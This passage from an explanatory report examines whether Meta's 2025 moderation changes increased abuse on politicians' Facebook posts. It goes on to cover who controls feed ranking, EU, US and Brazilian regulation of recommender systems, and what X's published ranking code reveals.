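In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a study that seems to contradict Meta's account. CCDH collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments from the six months before and the six months after Meta's changes, all on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most followers on the platform. It used an AI system to identify those that probably broke Meta's rules.

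| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times |

CCDH applied Meta's current rules to both periods, so the increase is in comments that Meta still bans. The looser wording can't explain it directly.

A Meta spokesperson replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025" and that the company couldn't respond in detail without seeing the full study. WIRED had sent Meta a list of the abusive comments cited in the study. Meta didn't comment on them, but many disappeared from Facebook in the hours before publication. The company has also rejected a claim that its changes led to more antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes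 fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

Meta and CCDH could both be right, because they measured different things. Prevalence covers everything people view on Facebook, and comments on 100 politicians' posts are a very small part of that. If those comments accounted for one in 10,000 views and the hateful share rose from 0.5% to 2%, prevalence across Facebook would rise by only 0.00015 percentage points. Meta reports prevalence in ranges 0.01 percentage points wide, so a fourfold increase in the abuse of these politicians wouldn't show.

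Prevalence also counts views, whereas CCDH counted comments. A threat that hardly anyone sees because it is at the bottom of a long thread adds one to CCDH's total but almost nothing to prevalence, even though the politician's staff may read it and have to call the police.

*More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025), a report by advocacy groups, cites Kaplan's statement that the new hate speech rules took effect worldwide immediately, while the changes to enforcement would reach other countries later. If so, a global average would have understated any increase in the United States.

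Meta's prevalence figure can also stay flat because the rules changed. If reviewers apply the policy in force at the time, a comment calling gay people mentally ill counted towards prevalence in 2024 but not in 2025. People could have seen more of what the old policy banned without the figure rising. Changes in how reviewers label the samples can affect it too.

### Whether Meta's changes caused the increase

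CCDH writes that abuse and the fall in enforcement "track one another almost exactly". A causal link is plausible because CCDH could collect only comments that were still on Facebook, so its counts depend on how many abusive comments people wrote and how many Meta removed. Suppose people wrote 1,000 abusive comments in each period. If Meta removed 80% of them before the changes and 40% afterwards, the number left up would triple from 200 to 600. Halving enforcement can therefore more than double the abuse that readers see, provided that the platform was catching most violations to begin with.

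But if the same thing had happened across Facebook, prevalence should have risen noticeably. Either the politicians' posts were unusual or most of the extra comments got few views.

The increase could also have other causes, such as people commenting more. The coverage of the study gives only a combined comment total for the two periods, and the change in the hateful share depends on how that total divides between them. If there were 4 million comments in each period, the share rose from 0.17% to 0.75%. If there were 2.5 million before and 5.5 million after, it only doubled, from 0.28% to 0.55%. If there were 1.5 million before and 6.5 million after, it did not change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the researchers also pointed to greater exposure to political content.

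The timing makes it harder to isolate the effect of Meta's decisions, because a new president took office in the same month and his first months gave people on both sides new reasons to be angry with their representatives. Threats can also surge without a change like Meta's. Christopher reports in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* that CCDH found a fivefold increase in violent threats and wishes of harm against candidates on X before the November 2026 midterms. That study covered only ten candidates in close races, but it suggests that the political calendar matters. CCDH's Facebook study had no comparison group, such as the same politicians' posts on a platform that had kept its rules.

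CCDH's AI system will also have made mistakes, and these matter more because violations are rare. If it wrongly flagged 0.02% of 4 million comments as threats, 800 of the 1,800 threats in the first period would be false. With the same number of comments and the same error rate, the second period would also contain 800 false threats. Real threats would then have risen from 1,000 to 6,800, a larger proportional increase than the reported rise from 1,800 to 7,600. Errors could explain the increase only if the system made many more of them in the second period.

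The study is good evidence that Meta left up far more abuse that it still bans on these politicians' posts, and weaker evidence that Meta's changes were the main reason. Meta's figures are reasonable evidence that the average user didn't see much more hateful conduct, as the company now defines it, but they can't rule out a large increase for people who attract a lot of abuse. The 100 politicians had about 77,500 abusive comments across the three categories in the second period, assuming no comment was counted twice. That is an average of more than four a day per politician, and under the new system someone may have to report them before Meta acts.

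Meta could settle much of this with an experiment. It could turn its old automated enforcement back on for comments on a random half of the politicians' posts, then compare the two halves on how many threats stay up, how many views those threats get and how many innocent comments Meta removes.

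## Who sets the priorities, and who can check them

Only Meta could run that experiment, because only Meta controls ranking and enforcement on its platforms. Company leaders make nearly all the decisions about what feeds promote and demote, but three other groups have some influence.

| Who | What they decide now | How |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Nearly all weights, signals, definitions and thresholds | Internal tests and executive decisions |
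| Users | Whom they follow, and a few settings | Following, muting, "not interested" buttons, choosing between feeds |
| Outside feed providers | The whole order of a feed, where the platform allows it | Custom feeds on Bluesky, browser extensions elsewhere |
| Legislators, regulators and courts | Limits on ranking and duties to explain it | Required options, risk assessments, bans on some recommendations |

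### Company leaders

Company leaders have the data to test a change and the staff to reverse it within days if it goes wrong. They also lose money if users or advertisers leave. But their interests differ from the public's, and they rarely have to explain themselves.

When Twitter published its code in 2023, readers found that the company was measuring how its feed treated Elon Musk's tweets, along with those of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Messing (2023) explains in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that Twitter fed these figures into the system it used to test changes. Twitter deleted that part of the code soon after people noticed it. The measurements would have shown engineers which changes reduced the owner's reach, but they don't prove that Twitter boosted Musk.

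Even the party figures could have distorted decisions. If accounts on one side share more misinformation, demoting misinformation will take more views from that side. A company that insisted on equal effects for both parties would then reject the demotion, however accurate it was.

Companies also routinely decide which users will go without a change while they test it. TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users, a control group, according to an internal review reported by Bloomberg. One of them was Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022. His feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him. A hospital would normally need consent and an ethics committee's approval to test a treatment, but American companies generally need neither to test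 a feed.

### Users and outside feed providers

Users have a case for setting the priorities because the time and attention being spent are theirs. After Twitter published its weights in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the large weight on negative feedback because it let people steer the system away from what they didn't want, but said more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. However, few people use the controls they have, and a user's choices can't protect others from the posts that user enjoys.

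X now also invites the public to propose changes to its code. Slashdot reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that engineers would consider these proposals. X still decides which to accept, and people who can write ranking code are not typical users.

Outside providers let users choose how posts are ranked without having to build a feed themselves. Anyone can build a feed for Bluesky, and users who switch to it keep their friends and followers, whereas people who dislike Facebook's ranking can't take their friends with them to a competitor. Outside feeds also let different communities use different definitions of toxicity.

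But an outside provider may learn a lot about what its users read, and it may rank content to provoke outrage or to favor a political party. Most people would probably also stay with the default, so whoever designs the default would keep most of the power.

### What European law requires

Legislators have the best claim to protect people who are affected by a feed but don't use it, because voters can remove them from office. They also have a motive to abuse this authority, since feeds may influence how people vote.

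The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly regulates how platforms make and explain their choices, and lets them set their own ranking weights. Article 27 requires all but the smallest platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others, but they don't have to publish the numerical weights.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year whether their services, including their ranking, create systemic risks, for instance to minors, elections or mental health. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. That version could show the newest posts first, but it could also show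 everybody the posts with the most likes, which would still reward engagement.

An option is also of little use if the app keeps switching it off. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought a case against Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to remember their choice.

The most important enforcement action so far concerns TikTok. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the company had probably failed to assess or reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called the action the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.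 TikTok can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argue that the harm comes from repetition. A classifier that scores one video at a time can't detect that harm, because it gives the hundredth diet video the same score as the first.

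The Commission also says that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while. Tests by Kaplan and colleagues only partly support this, because the topics that returned were ones the accounts had started watching again.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals like viewing time. The proposed KIDS Act would ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Because of the word "solely", a platform could arguably comply by adding predicted survey answers to its formula with a weight close to zero, which would leave the order of the feed almost unchanged. Regulators would have to check how much the predicted answers change what children see.

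The TikTok findings were the Commission's third against the company in 2026, after one on addictive design and one on minors' accounts. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission also objected to addictive features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations. In January it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of X's recommender systems, including the move to a model based on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

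### Feeds as protected speech in the United States

American legislators have much less freedom to regulate ranking, because the First Amendment protects editorial choices. In 2021 Florida banned large platforms from using ranking to raise or lower posts by or about political candidates. Texas banned them from making posts less visible because of the viewpoint they expressed. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged both laws.

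In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the two cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Five justices also agreed that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. They said a state may not override those choices to promote "its own vision of ideological balance". Three other justices said this part of the opinion was not binding.

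The majority left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' online behavior. A platform that demotes posts it considers toxic, or promotes those it considers bridging, applies its own standards and has a strong claim to protection, while one that only predicts clicks may have a weaker claim. Few real feeds are purely one or the other, since even an engagement formula contains weights that somebody chose.

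Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company is still expressing itself if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what counts as hateful. The question has become more pressing as platforms use language models for more of these decisions.

State laws on feeds for minors depend on a question the majority left open, which is whether a personalised feed is expressive. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing minors feeds personalised with their data unless a parent agrees, but still allows posts from accounts the minors have chosen to follow. NetChoice sued, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the restrictions on feeds. It held that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how it works, and that NetChoice could not settle this for all its members at once. The court blocked a separate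 rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases that November. They can present evidence about their own systems, but the more a company emphasises its editorial judgment to win First Amendment protection, the harder it becomes to claim that its feed simply gives people what they want.

SB 976 at first applied only to users a platform knew to be minors, but it requires platforms to check ages from January 2027. New York passed a similar law in 2024. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published draft rules in September 2025.

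### Brazil's election filter

Florida tried to stop platforms from interfering with candidates' reach, while Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) told platforms to stop recommending candidates altogether. The Brazilian rule dates from February 2024 and aims to prevent technology companies from tilting elections, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Atacada pelos EUA, regra do TSE evita privilégio de candidatos por algoritmos* (2026).

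X responded with code called Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which it activated on 16 August, the first day of the official campaign (The Brazilian Report, 2026). The filter keeps posts from candidates' registered accounts out of For You, X's default feed, for users who don't follow those accounts. The posts still appear on the candidates' profiles and in search.

The rule allows candidates to pay for promotion as long as they identify the campaign. But X bans political advertising in Brazil, so candidates can't buy back the reach they have lost there.

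Sarah B. Rogers, a senior US State Department official, called the filter "censorship". Renata Gil, a judge who directs the TSE's international affairs, replied that the court removes nothing and leaves voluntary choices alone. She objects only to what is "artificial". The distinction between voluntary and artificial is not entirely clear, because Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking on X influences whom people choose to follow.

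The rule's premise has some support. The Brazilian Report cites an audit of 323 automated TikTok accounts during the 2024 US election. Accounts set up to look Republican received about 11.5% more content matching their politics than those set up to look Democratic, and engagement figures could not explain the gap.

Even though the filter treats all candidates equally, newcomers lose the largest share of their views, as they do under X's stricter rules for recommended posts. If a newcomer with 10,000 views a day loses 95% of them and a famous politician with a million loses 30%, the politician goes from having 100 times as many views as the newcomer to having 1,400 times as many. But the filter also stops a platform's owner from quietly recommending a favoured candidate to millions of strangers.

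The rule was also hard to apply. X broke it and had to update its algorithm within ten days of the campaign's start, Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo* (2026) reports. The TSE then gave X 24 hours to explain its treatment of more than 1,500 candidates' accounts. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations* (2026) leaves it unclear whether the filter had hidden these accounts or missed them. Either way, the court was worried that X was treating candidates differently, which the rule was meant to prevent. X argued that the rule had gaps and asked for its suspension, according to Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026).

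In September a regional court also ordered Instagram and Facebook to stop recommending a video by Nikolas Ferreira, a candidate for Congress, to people who didn't follow him. The penalty for disobeying was R$50,000 a day, according to *TRE-MG determina que Justiça Eleitoral julgue recomendações algorítmicas de candidatos* (2026).

On 23 October, two days before the presidential runoff, the TSE gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain how their algorithms worked. Executive Digest's *Brasil/Eleições* (2026) reports that the companies were suspected of favouring Flávio Bolsonaro over President Lula. Lula's campaign also suspected that Bolsonaro was publishing posts jointly with allies to get round the rule. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE rejeita pedido de Lula para proibir plataformas de recomendar perfis* (2026) reports that the court refused the campaign's request to stop platforms from recommending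 Ferreira and another ally, Pablo Marçal.

Any filter that works from a list of accounts misses the same message when it comes from accounts that aren't on the list. A platform that stops recommending a candidate's own posts can still recommend posts from thousands of supporters who repeat the candidate's message. Extending the rule to those supporters would limit the political speech of ordinary citizens.

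### How the Brazilian court could check

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, required companies with platforms that had more than 5 million users in the country to submit compliance plans, as Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans. Can It Enforce Them?* explains. But Kassio Nunes Marques, the court's president, had weakened the draft rules. The final version required no external audit and let companies withhold some data as trade secrets.

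X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) describes the risk of X's recommender systems amplifying harmful content as low. It also says that the public can inspect X's code and see that it contains no explicit factors for promoting or suppressing political content. The election filter is arguably such a factor, although X applies it to candidates of every party. The plan adds that the Brazilian subsidiary has no technical or legal means of changing how X works, so the company that answers to the court can't alter the ranking itself.

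In a separate case, a coalition of parties complained that Facebook was selectively restricting the reach of the coalition's posts. The TSE issued 17 temporary orders. In TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the reporting judge found that Facebook had obeyed the orders late and only in part, and proposed a fine. But he also noted that this fast procedure does not allow expert examination or complex technical evidence. A coalition would therefore need proof of unequal treatment before going to court, and most of that proof would be on Facebook's servers.

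### What X's published code can show

X has published far more about its ranking than its competitors have. Its first release of 2026, in January, contained code for the new Grok-based system but no weights. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes for developers, but the second release came in mid-May.

That release was still incomplete. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, counted more than 60 settings that the code used but did not define. One file had a syntax error that would have stopped it from running. xAI described the same release as including a runnable pipeline. Both accounts could be right if the pipeline works separately from the rest of the code. Roberg also pointed out that the settings' names are informative even without their values, because they show what the company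 thinks is worth adjusting.

The August release was much more useful. It added the weights, filters and other settings, and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. Coleman said outsiders could now run some of the systems, including the ranker. Outsiders could already tell from names in the May code that X had a weight for reports and a discount for repeated authors, but the August release showed how large they were.

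X still withholds the data it used to train the ranking model, the live version of that model and the prompts it gives to language models that judge posts. These omissions matter because the score depends on the predictions as well as the weights. Suppose a post has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a reply. With the August weights, it scores 0.22. If the live model underestimated the chance of a reply for posts of this kind and put it at 0.02, the score would fall to 0.12. Someone reading the code couldn't detect this error, because the formula and weights would still be correct.

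Similarly, a reader can see that X penalises posts a language model has labelled as spam, but can't see what the model was told to count as spam, because the prompts are missing.

In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), several researchers said the January release was little help in understanding how X works. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argued that any bias now lies in the trained model, where readers of the code can't find it. The August release addressed the complaint about missing weights but not Wiedemann's.

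Wiedemann also claimed that the model favours right-wing content because it has learned that anger attracts attention. Researchers can't confirm either this claim or X's denial from the code, so they have to look at what the system shows people.

To investigate TikTok, the Commission's staff analysed about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Gauthier and colleagues measured the political effects of X's feed without the company's help. Tests like these measure the effect of the whole system, including the parts that X withholds. The code is more useful for working out why a feed behaves as it does and what to change.

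Outside tests also have limits. The Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so the public has to trust the Commission as well. Independent researchers need data, which companies can make expensive. Messing notes that Twitter was charging about $500,000 a year for data access when it released its code in 2023.

European law has begun to give researchers more access to platform data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. But they may use it only to study systemic risks in the EU, so researchers investigating whether a feed favoured a candidate in Brazil would need another source of evidence.
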